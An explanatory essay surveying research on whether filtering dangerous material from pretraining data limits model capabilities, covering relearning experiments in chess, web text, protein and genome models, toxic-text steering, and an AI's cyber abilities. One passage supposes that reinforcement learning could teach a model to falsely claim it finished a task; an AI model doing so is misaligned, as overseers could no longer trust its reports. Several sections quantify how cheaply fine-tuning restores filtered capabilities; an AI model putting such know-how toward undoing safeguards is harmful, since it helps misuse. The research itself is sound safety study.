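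A model trained on one way of answering a check also failed to infer another. The researchers took the smallest model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal replies to such checks rose from 57 to 90 per cent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to blocking fell from 39 to 35 per cent, just as it did after training on 3,072 ordinary moves. This was a single training run with only 92 test positions that required blocking, so it needs repeating.

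### How much comes from the rest of the corpus

Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for how well a model does when it has learned from only some of the examples of a skill. It uses odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. A 95 per cent chance of being right is therefore odds of 19. The formula starts from the assumption that the odds lie between those of a model trained on all the examples and those of a model trained on none:

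odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of examples left in, and all the models have the same background loss. The next step is to define t, the support from the rest of the corpus, so that

t / (1 + t) = odds(0) / odds(1)

If the examples of the skill together count as 1, t is roughly what everything else in the corpus is worth. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting t gives

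odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + t) / (1 + t)

The log odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, therefore shift by ln((f + t)/(1 + t)).

In chess, t fell from about 0.15 in models that had made little progress to about 0.015 in the most advanced ones. If the fully trained model gets a question right 95 per cent of the time, its odds of being right are 19 to 1. With no examples left and t at 0.15, the filtered model's odds are 19 × 0.15/1.15, or about 2.5, so it is right about 71 per cent of the time. With t at 0.015, its odds are about 0.28, so it is right about 22 per cent of the time. The table also shows results for a filter that misses some examples.

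| Share of examples left in | Right answers, t = 0.15 | Right answers, t = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 22% |
| 3% | 75% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% | 68% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

The table holds the full model at 95 per cent for simplicity, but that model improves as training goes on, so the drop from 71 to 22 per cent does not mean that a filtered model gets worse. In the chess experiments, the odds for models trained without the replies grew 1.5-fold over this range of progress, while the odds for fully trained models grew fivefold. The table also describes only one question, and when averaged over positions of varying difficulty, the log odds shifted only 55 to 67 per cent as much.

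The second column of results matters most for premise 3(c). For the more advanced model, the 3 per cent of examples that the filter missed are worth twice as much as the rest of the corpus. A developer with such a model has more reason to worry about those examples than about what the model can infer.

It is less certain how far the formula applies outside chess. Its derivation assumes that withholding examples changes what a model predicts from a position but not how the model represents it. For chess, with t measured directly and nothing adjusted to fit, the predictions were off by 0.04 to 0.09 in log odds. For six skills in the other domains, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7. An error of 1.7 means that when the formula predicts 50 per cent, the actual figure is about 85 or 15 per cent. The formula was more accurate for these skills once Marosi and Antal fitted it to each one, but it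 then describes results more than it predicts them.

### Why the gap widens while relearning gets cheaper

As training continues, a model with all the examples comes to give nearly all its probability to legal replies to a check. A model without them can improve only as far as the rest of the corpus allows, so the gap between them widens. In chess, the model without examples still gave about half its probability to illegal moves. Over one stretch of training, the gap in log odds from the model with all the examples grew by 1.39 for models with none and by 0.22 for models that kept 30 per cent.

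The same training teaches the filtered model nearly everything else the skill requires, such as where the pieces stand, which squares they attack and which moves are strong, so it has little left to learn once the examples return. A 64-million-parameter model trained without replies to check gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. Marosi and Antal then let the replies count towards the loss again, and within the first million tokens the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same because it could already tell good replies from bad ones.

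The researchers counted the tokens a model needed to reach a set level during relearning and compared that with the number a new model of the same size needed. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1 per cent as many. The figure rises to between 3 and 7.5 per cent if it includes the tokens from a preparatory stage, which contained none of the withheld replies.

Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network learns any new rule faster than an untrained one. They invented a control rule by scrambling the replies to check with a fixed code, so that each correct move stood for some other move. Untrained models learned the real and scrambled rules at speeds within 6 per cent of each other. Models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Most of the saving in tokens therefore came from knowledge that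 fits the real rule, at least in the more advanced models.

The number of tokens needed also fell at a regular rate. A chess model without the skill needed about 30 per cent of the tokens a new model would when an ordinary model at the same stage of training would only just have reached the set level. For each further unit of log odds by which the ordinary model exceeded that level, this share fell about tenfold, to roughly 3 per cent and then 0.3 per cent. The decline was about as steep in web text, but only fourfold per unit for the molecular strings.

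A filtered model's own score is a poor guide to how much further training it would need to learn the missing skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the scores ranked pairs correctly by this measure 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Using the performance of an ordinary model at the same stage ranked 85 per cent of pairs correctly. The clearest example comes from the molecular models. Chemists write a digit to show where a ring of atoms closes, and a model that had never trained on this gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04 per cent. After the examples returned, two updates to its weights raised the probability to 36 per cent. An evaluator who tested only the filtered model could not have distinguished it from one that was far from learning the skill, because both would have appeared completely ignorant.

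These findings explain two trends that Rathi and Radford had reported separately: in larger models, filtering damages a skill more, and restoring the skill takes a smaller share of the original training.

### Capital cities and a programming language

Marosi and Antal repeated the relearning test on 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text. In one experiment, they withheld the capitals of countries in the same way, leaving the names in the text. They then let the capitals count again at six points in each of two training runs.

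Starting from its three latest snapshots, one model reached the set level with 15, 11 and 1.8 per cent of the tokens an ordinary model had needed, and the other with 22, 12 and 1.1 per cent. Neither model reached it from its three earliest snapshots before the test ended. When the researchers scrambled the capitals so that each country had the wrong one, the first model's latest snapshot needed 12 times as many tokens as it did for the true capitals, while a new model needed only 1.3 times as many.

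The most realistic experiment used a document filter to remove 97 per cent of the text containing Rust, a programming language. The model trained on the filtered text predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ordinary model. The researchers then trained the filtered model on unfiltered text, about 0.2 per cent of which was Rust. It closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of the number the ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

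That figure makes relearning look easier than it was, because it leaves out the Rust that the filter had missed earlier. With that included, the filtered model had read 28 per cent as much Rust as the ordinary model had when it reached the same accuracy.

The model also recovered the vocabulary of Rust well before it could write the language. Marosi and Antal asked both models to complete 212 short programs, ten times each, and counted how many compiled, meaning that a computer accepts them as valid code. At the start of the retraining, 18 per cent of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45 per cent of the ordinary model's. The filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting terms after 40 million tokens, but only 20 per cent of its programs compiled after 126 million. The rate reached 37 per cent after 500 million tokens, equivalent to 13 per cent of the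 original training. The ordinary model, which had continued training on the same text, was then at 41 per cent. Few of either model's programs did what they were supposed to (6 per cent for the filtered model and 8 per cent for the ordinary one). These results come from a single training run.

Results were similar for smaller models when whole subjects were left out. The researchers trained 12 models, with 20 to 300 million parameters, without any documents on astronomy, in Rust or in Chinese. Eleven later closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5 per cent of the subject text an ordinary model had needed, but only one closed three quarters of it in the time allowed. This share did not shrink as the models grew. The claim that relearning takes fewer resources as AI advances therefore has much better support for narrow skills than for whole subjects.

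EleutherAI's filtered models, which were about the same size as the Rust model, still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055 per cent of those models' original training, whereas they retrained their Rust model for up to 13 per cent. But Marosi and Antal's 500 million tokens included only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust, while all of EleutherAI's came from papers on the target subject. EleutherAI's models therefore saw far more relevant text and still recovered less. Neither study settles the question, but the difference may be because the biology exam depended more on separate facts or because EleutherAI's standard for full recovery was stricter.

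### Skills a model never had and skills it lost

The experiments also give a cleaner comparison of filtering with unlearning than earlier studies did. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to answer checks and removed the skill, either by withholding replies to checks from further training until the model forgot them or by applying one of two unlearning methods, including one based on RMU. They compared these models with others of the same size and background loss that had never had the skill.

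Starting from the same probability of a legal reply, models that had never learned to reply to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had unlearned it needed to regain it. When only a tenth of the replies to check were put back into the training data, the models that had never had the skill learned it in 5 of 13 cases. The models that had lost it succeeded in 51 of 52, and half of those had already regained it during the preparatory stage. One unlearning method failed even when the training data contained no replies to check. After 12 steps of training on the rest of chess, the scores of the models treated with this method had risen to between 81 and 91 per cent, while those of the models that had never had the skill had barely changed.

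The factor of 5 to 20 applies only to chess. It was 4 to 11 for molecular strings and 0.8 to 2.7 for a grammatical skill in web text. In the grammatical case, though, the models were still better at the skill after removal than models that had never had it. A small leak also reduced the advantage. Chess models that had kept 3 per cent of the replies needed a quarter as much retraining as models that had kept none.

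The changes that restored a skill were small, amounting to 1.5 per cent of the overall size of the weights in one 64-million-parameter chess model. When Marosi and Antal added these changes to later snapshots from the same training run, the snapshots gained the skill without further training. The changes did nothing for a model that had started from different random weights. If this holds for large models, somebody who restores a skill in one release could transfer it to later releases from the same run with almost no extra work.

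### How far chess stands in for weapons

In chess, the rules about check follow almost entirely from how the pieces move, which every game shows. Some knowledge about weapons also follows from general physics or chemistry, and the Livermore physicists made a lot of progress using that kind. Other knowledge comes from experiments, and if the only papers that report a measurement are missing from the corpus, a model can at best estimate the result from theory. EleutherAI's filtered models were trained on nearly all the rest of biology and still scored near chance on the fill-in test, so at that size they had not inferred much of what the filter removed.

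Capital cities resemble experimental results more closely, since nobody can deduce the name "Ulaanbaatar" from the rest of geography. But the names stayed in the text that Marosi and Antal used, and the models kept learning which country each city belongs to. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can start to use a fact that was in its training text all along, not that a model can work out a fact missing from that text.

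Dangerous knowledge is also much rarer than checks in chess. Because t compares the rest of the corpus with the direct examples, it could be larger for a subject with very few direct examples, and removing them would then make less difference. But a model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 billion tokens is weak by current standards. Olmo 3 trained on more than a thousand times as much text. If the chess results carried over to models like that, a filtered model relying on inference alone would be further behind an unfiltered one, and relearning would take even less training. Nobody has tested either prediction at that scale.

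Mistakes matter more in practical work than on these tests, because one wrong answer can make a whole task fail. Suppose a task needs five right answers, and the chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. An unfiltered model that gets each answer right 95 per cent of the time completes the task 77 per cent of the time. A filtered model that is right 71 per cent of the time completes it 18 per cent of the time, and one that is right 22 per cent of the time completes it about once in 2,000 attempts. As with deployment filters, these errors would hinder novices more than experts, who can correct some of them.

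The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments let a filtered model reason at length and run calculations, as current models can. The chess and web-text tests measured what a model predicts immediately, and Treutlein and colleagues deliberately ruled out written reasoning. The physicists at Livermore, by contrast, spent over two years calculating, discarding ideas and trying again to produce their design. A filtered model that reasoned for long enough might recover much more than its first answers suggest. It would still have to find out whether it was right, which at Livermore took the laboratory's own weapons experts.

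## Facts, skills and tendencies

Models learn facts from text, such as the name of a capital city. They also learn skills, such as replying to a check in chess, and tendencies, such as a habit of insulting people. Withholding text limits some of these much better than others.

A fact is a piece of information, such as the temperature at which a laboratory has to keep a certain culture. A skill, such as programming or reasoning, is the ability to do a range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A tendency is a disposition in Harding and Sharadin's sense, meaning something the model usually does, such as being hostile or deceiving people. A dangerous answer can draw on all three, because helping with an attack requires detailed information, the ability to plan and a tendency to comply with such requests.

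EleutherAI speculates that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge. It was trying to reconcile its own results in biology with two studies from 2025 in which models trained on toxic or harmful text were sometimes safer than models trained without it.

Filtering plausibly works for facts, since a filter may be able to catch every paper that reports a particular measurement. Hostility, by contrast, appears in many kinds of text, including novels, court reports and football forums. EleutherAI's hypothesis doesn't cover general skills, which a model can pick up from almost any text in a field.

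### Where Mythos Preview's cyber capability came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One of the flaws it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

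Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's cyber capabilities to general gains, saying they "are a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". ("Agentic" tasks are those a model works through in many steps, using tools.) Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weaknesses in it. The news site CyberScoop, quoted by the security association ASIS, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for cybersecurity.

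Anthropic supports its account with the model's record scores on programming tests. The scores show that the two abilities rose together, as one would expect if the account is right, but they don't prove that one caused the other. The evidence that the improvement was real is stronger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

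Some of these attacks were not in any public document. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that outside researchers built from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions. One of its attacks used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. He writes that the model succeeded "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

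Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The real attacks on these contracts became public only after the models' training data ended, so a filter for published accounts of them would have had nothing to remove. Mythos Preview still exploited all 12 flaws in simulation. Removing the general literature on software attacks might have made a difference, but none of these tests included a model trained without it.

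Anthropic has tried to weaken a model's cyber capabilities without weakening the rest of the model. According to ITPro, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" them while training Claude Opus 4.7, its next release. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 still made a large gain in coding, and thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes its cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This suggests that coding can improve without an equal improvement in cyber capability. But the separation was incomplete, since every model except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed on one of the 12 smart contracts.

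Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. It first gave access to its launch partners and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In October 2026, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with less blocking than ordinary customers get.

### How practice can teach what no document contains

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results, and for many tasks a computer can check the result without knowing how to reach it. In a simple version, the model attempts the same task many times, and each attempt changes a weight w by

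change in w = η × (r − r̄) × ∂ ln p(y | x)/∂w

Here x is the task, y is the attempt, p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, r is its score (for example, 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails), r̄ is the average score of all the attempts, and η sets the size of the step. Attempts that score above average become more probable, and those that score below average less probable. The solution doesn't have to appear in any document, because the model learns from text it has written itself.

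Suppose a task takes three steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It completes the task once in a thousand attempts on average, so an evaluator would probably record that it can't do the task. But the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63 per cent, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked. If training eventually raises each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the task 73 per cent of the time. The model may have learned each step from ordinary documents, but it learned to combine them through practice.

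If the model never succeeds, every attempt scores 0, none is above average, and the weights don't change. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes the pretrained model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work on both sides. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems into harder ones and found that training on these consistently worked better than training on the originals. This suggests that practising combining skills is useful, but it doesn't show whether the pretrained models could have solved the harder problems with enough attempts.

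Both views are a problem for a developer who relies on filtering. If a model can build a dangerous skill from harmless parts through practice, the filter has to remove those parts. For attacks on software, they include how programs use memory and how to find out why one crashes, which every good programmer needs to know. The developer can also leave out practice tasks that involve breaking into systems, but that would not be enough if CyberScoop's report is right that Mythos Preview became good at this without special training. It is unclear how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning, because Anthropic attributes it to coding and reasoning without saying how much each stage of training contributed.

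Reinforcement learning is a smaller worry for laboratory biology than for programming. A computer can test thousands of programs in the time it takes a culture to grow, but it can't tell from a written procedure alone whether the procedure works. A model can practise reasoning about biology, but it can't discover a missing measurement that way.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Filtering for toxicity shows why tendencies differ from facts and skills. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were also worse at recognising it. Worse recognition matters to a developer who wants the model to avoid toxic language, because later training has to teach it what to avoid.

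Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. These posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, and an automated tool rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

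The researchers then used steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. They tried three strengths and measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much damage steering did. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
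|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The benefit was greatest when about 10 per cent of the training data came from 4chan, and shrank above that share.

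The strong steering that produced the most impressive figures also raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had before. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. For example, the 4chan model with medium steering is far better than the clean model with strong steering on the first set of prompts and slightly worse on the second.

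Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how models store rare features. A model has more features to represent than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is the direction of a feature, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, steering away from one damages the other. A model that has read more toxic text may give toxicity a direction of its own, which is easier to suppress.

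The size of the benefit also depended on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers lowered toxicity on the first set of prompts only from 39.3 to 37.6 when the training data included 10 per cent 4chan. A method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it from 38.9 to 27.5. Strong steering cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model, but with 200 prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

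Adding toxic text is also riskier for open-weight models, because users who leave out the steering get the model in the second row of the table.

### Explaining harm during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept harmful material in the training data but changed how it was presented. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful pages to explain the subject and its dangers. For instance, the model turned a page about postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into essays on ethics.

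They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text, then gave all of them the same refusal training, after which nearly all the models refused nearly everything. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which weakened their refusals. The model trained on raw web text then complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8 per cent. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent, adding the refusal dialogues to 25.1 per cent, and adding the essays to 20 per cent.

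The researchers reduced the rate to about 8 per cent by also inserting a warning marker throughout harmful passages in pretraining. As the finished model generated text, a search procedure discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the marker was used only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but keeping only the pages with a score of 0 also removes a lot of history and news, and the loss of variety might have contributed. The refusal dialogues may have helped simply because they gave the model much more practice in refusing. EleutherAI tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. The filtered models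 were also vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

The two 2025 studies do not contradict the results on biology, because they measured something else. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, whether or not its answers would have been useful. Not knowing what an insult is does not make a model polite, but a model that lacks a scientific fact is unhelpful to an attacker who needs it, however readily the model complies.

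A model can avoid harm only if its activations differ between harmful and harmless cases, because refusal training and steering both act on that difference. When a subject has been filtered out of the training data, its unfamiliar words can create the difference, as they probably did in Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment. But hostility and deceit use ordinary words. "You did a wonderful job" can be praise or mockery, and the same false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake. To tell them apart, the model has to know something about what people mean and why they say it, which it learns partly from examples of people behaving badly.

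Neither study tested deceit, and filtering seems even less promising for it. History, fiction and news are full of deception, so a model without examples of it would understand very little about people. Reinforcement learning could also teach deceit without any examples. If a model scores well by falsely claiming to have finished a task, training with the formula above makes such claims more likely.

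### Written knowledge and laboratory work

Even if a model has the facts and skills needed to answer, and tends to do so, its user may still fail at the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

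Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The models may have helped with individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

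People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, so although their users ordered supplies sooner, they didn't order the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hands-on techniques.

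Language models appear much more helpful in written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved biology problems on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. An evaluator who saw only those results would expect far more help in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues observed.

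The trial also bears on training-data filters, because a filter can remove only the help a model would have given. If unfiltered models barely changed how many novices finished, filtering could hardly have reduced that number much. This applies to novices working alone for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. A trained biologist stuck on one problem might have gained more from the same models, or nothing at all.

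The trial also can't show how much later models would help. Better models should get sequences and materials wrong less often, and people are getting more practice at using models. Pipetting will probably improve more slowly, although 60 per cent of the participants with models were already uploading photographs for advice. The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's later concern about Fable 5 and biological weapons, since none of the participants used a model nearly as capable.

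## Restoring withheld knowledge through fine-tuning, documents and search

Premise 3(d) is that developers cannot stop people from restoring the knowledge they left out of a model. Anyone who has the model's weights can train it further on the missing material, and a user who can only type prompts can paste the material in or let the model search for it. Advocates of filtering accept that both routes exist. How much these routes weaken a filter depends on the resources they require and how much of the missing ability they restore.

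### Protein models trained without viruses

The most detailed measurements of what it takes to restore withheld knowledge come from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn to predict them much as it predicts words. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and several other organisations trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used open family of models that learn by filling in hidden letters.

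The full collection held 49.5 million sequences. The researchers made four filtered versions of it but trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the full collection and the two strictest versions.

| Proteins removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
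| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Filtering worsened performance almost entirely on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on them by 0.102 nats and the strictest by 0.161, although the strictest removed 42 times as many sequences. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

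Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt larger models more on viral proteins. In a second test, the researchers had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but raised the score of the model trained without them by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. A third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. At the largest size, removing all viral proteins lowered the score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly improved results on the rest.

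These averages combine very different results across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for more than three quarters of the largest model's extra loss on viral proteins, and they are the only family for which its mutation rankings clearly got worse. For the influenza family, the mutation-ranking score fell by just 0.018. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so there was more performance to lose. A developer who reported only the average could leave readers thinking that the filter also protected against influenza.

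The narrower filters mostly affected the models' performance on the virus families they removed. This is some evidence against premise 3(c), since the models did not readily generalize from the remaining families to the missing ones.

### The price of putting it back

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on viral proteins and recorded when each first matched an unfiltered model of the same size. They counted the arithmetic operations and converted them into rented time on an H100, a graphics processor common in AI work:

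cost = operations ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600) × $4

The processor can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second. The researchers assume it runs at 34 per cent of that speed, and an hour costs $4. The largest model needed between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12–20 hours and $47–79. The other dollar figures in this table come from applying the same formula to the paper's operation counts.

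| Model size (parameters) | Matching the unfiltered model at filling in hidden letters | Matching it at ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

By the same formula, pretraining the largest model would cost nearly $20,000, so undoing the filter costs less than 0.5% as much. The $79 was for a group of proteins on which performance recovered slowly, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. For the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on proteins from pathogens on official control lists cost only $4–6. The restored models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins and still lagged on a few of the mutation tests at the end.

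The researchers trained each model only once, and they checked the largest one at only four points during its recovery on the hidden-letter test, which is why that range is so wide. They also stopped pretraining at under a third of ESM-2's usual length, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing, so a fully trained model might take more fine-tuning to restore. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is very different from an ability to cause harm, and ESM-2 models are rather poor at viral proteins even without a filter.

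The price also leaves out finding and preparing the data. The researchers defend this omission for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but warn that this reasoning may not hold elsewhere. They make the same reservation about their estimate for text. EleutherAI had fine-tuned its models for roughly 17 hours on two processors, which the protein researchers read as the total for four runs. One run would then take close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. That assumes somebody already has a suitable collection of documents and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Some of the people a filter is meant to stop lack both the documents and the skills.

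The protein researchers describe $50 as the price of reversing the safeguard, but that is an overstatement, because EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when the run ended. The $50 covered restoring a large part of the missing knowledge, and nobody has measured the price of restoring the rest. The exact figure hardly matters, though. If the 17 hours had covered a single run, it would have cost $170, which would deter very few people who had already assembled 305 million tokens of specialist papers.

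Only one person needs to restore a model, because they can publish the new weights. Everyone who downloads them gets the result without needing the data, skill or money to fine-tune the model themselves. The protein researchers withheld their models, the filtered and removed data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk of misuse.

Restricting access to data is therefore more promising. The protein models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it, so withholding such data could limit what anyone can train into a model. This could work for data that laboratories have yet to produce, but it can do little about sequences that have been public for years.

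### A genome model that recovered less

Evo 2 is a DNA language model that its developers trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on genomes of human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between. Guessing blindly among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4.

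The released model had a median perplexity of 3.83 on the 12 unfamiliar viruses. Further training lowered this to 3.55, which is still close to guessing. A control model given extra training on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two further-trained models was not statistically significant. The first of these models reached 2.16 on the genomes it had just trained on, so much of what it learned may have been specific to them.

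Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies, although none had trained on that virus. The released model did no better than chance. The retrained model ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this purpose, does so 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the retrained model processes at once, which may have reduced its accuracy, and they did not test whether it could generate new sequences.

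Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a faster recovery in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. After less than an hour on one H100, which would cost under $4 at the rate above, the same version of Evo 2 predicted a withheld type of virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences. They also found that the released model's activations held some information about the effects of viral mutations, despite the filter. But the model's predictions of those effects correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues call far too low for reliable misuse.

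Nobody outside the project can say what share of Evo 2's ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. The protein researchers trained their own unfiltered models to make this comparison possible. The biological results show that further training takes few resources, but the abilities it restores are still modest. Such recovery will matter more once unfiltered models are more capable.

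### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

If filtering alone is cheap to undo, a developer might try to make relearning harder from the start. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in DETER, using medicine as the subject to keep out. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus, as an ordinary filter would. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form,

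new w = w + c × η × ∂L(medical text)/∂w

where w is a weight, L the loss, η the usual step size and c a multiplier, set at 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Ordinary training subtracts this term to lower the loss. Here the model practises being bad at medicine while it learns everything else.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched an unfiltered model's. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed 3 times as much text as one with filtering alone. The ratio rose to 4 at 224 million, 14 at 521 million and 20 at 1 billion. At the largest size, the ratio was only 2.2 for token filtering and 1.5 for RMU, the unlearning method. Suppression barely changed the loss on general text, but it raised the loss on biology exam answers by 0.59 nats, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

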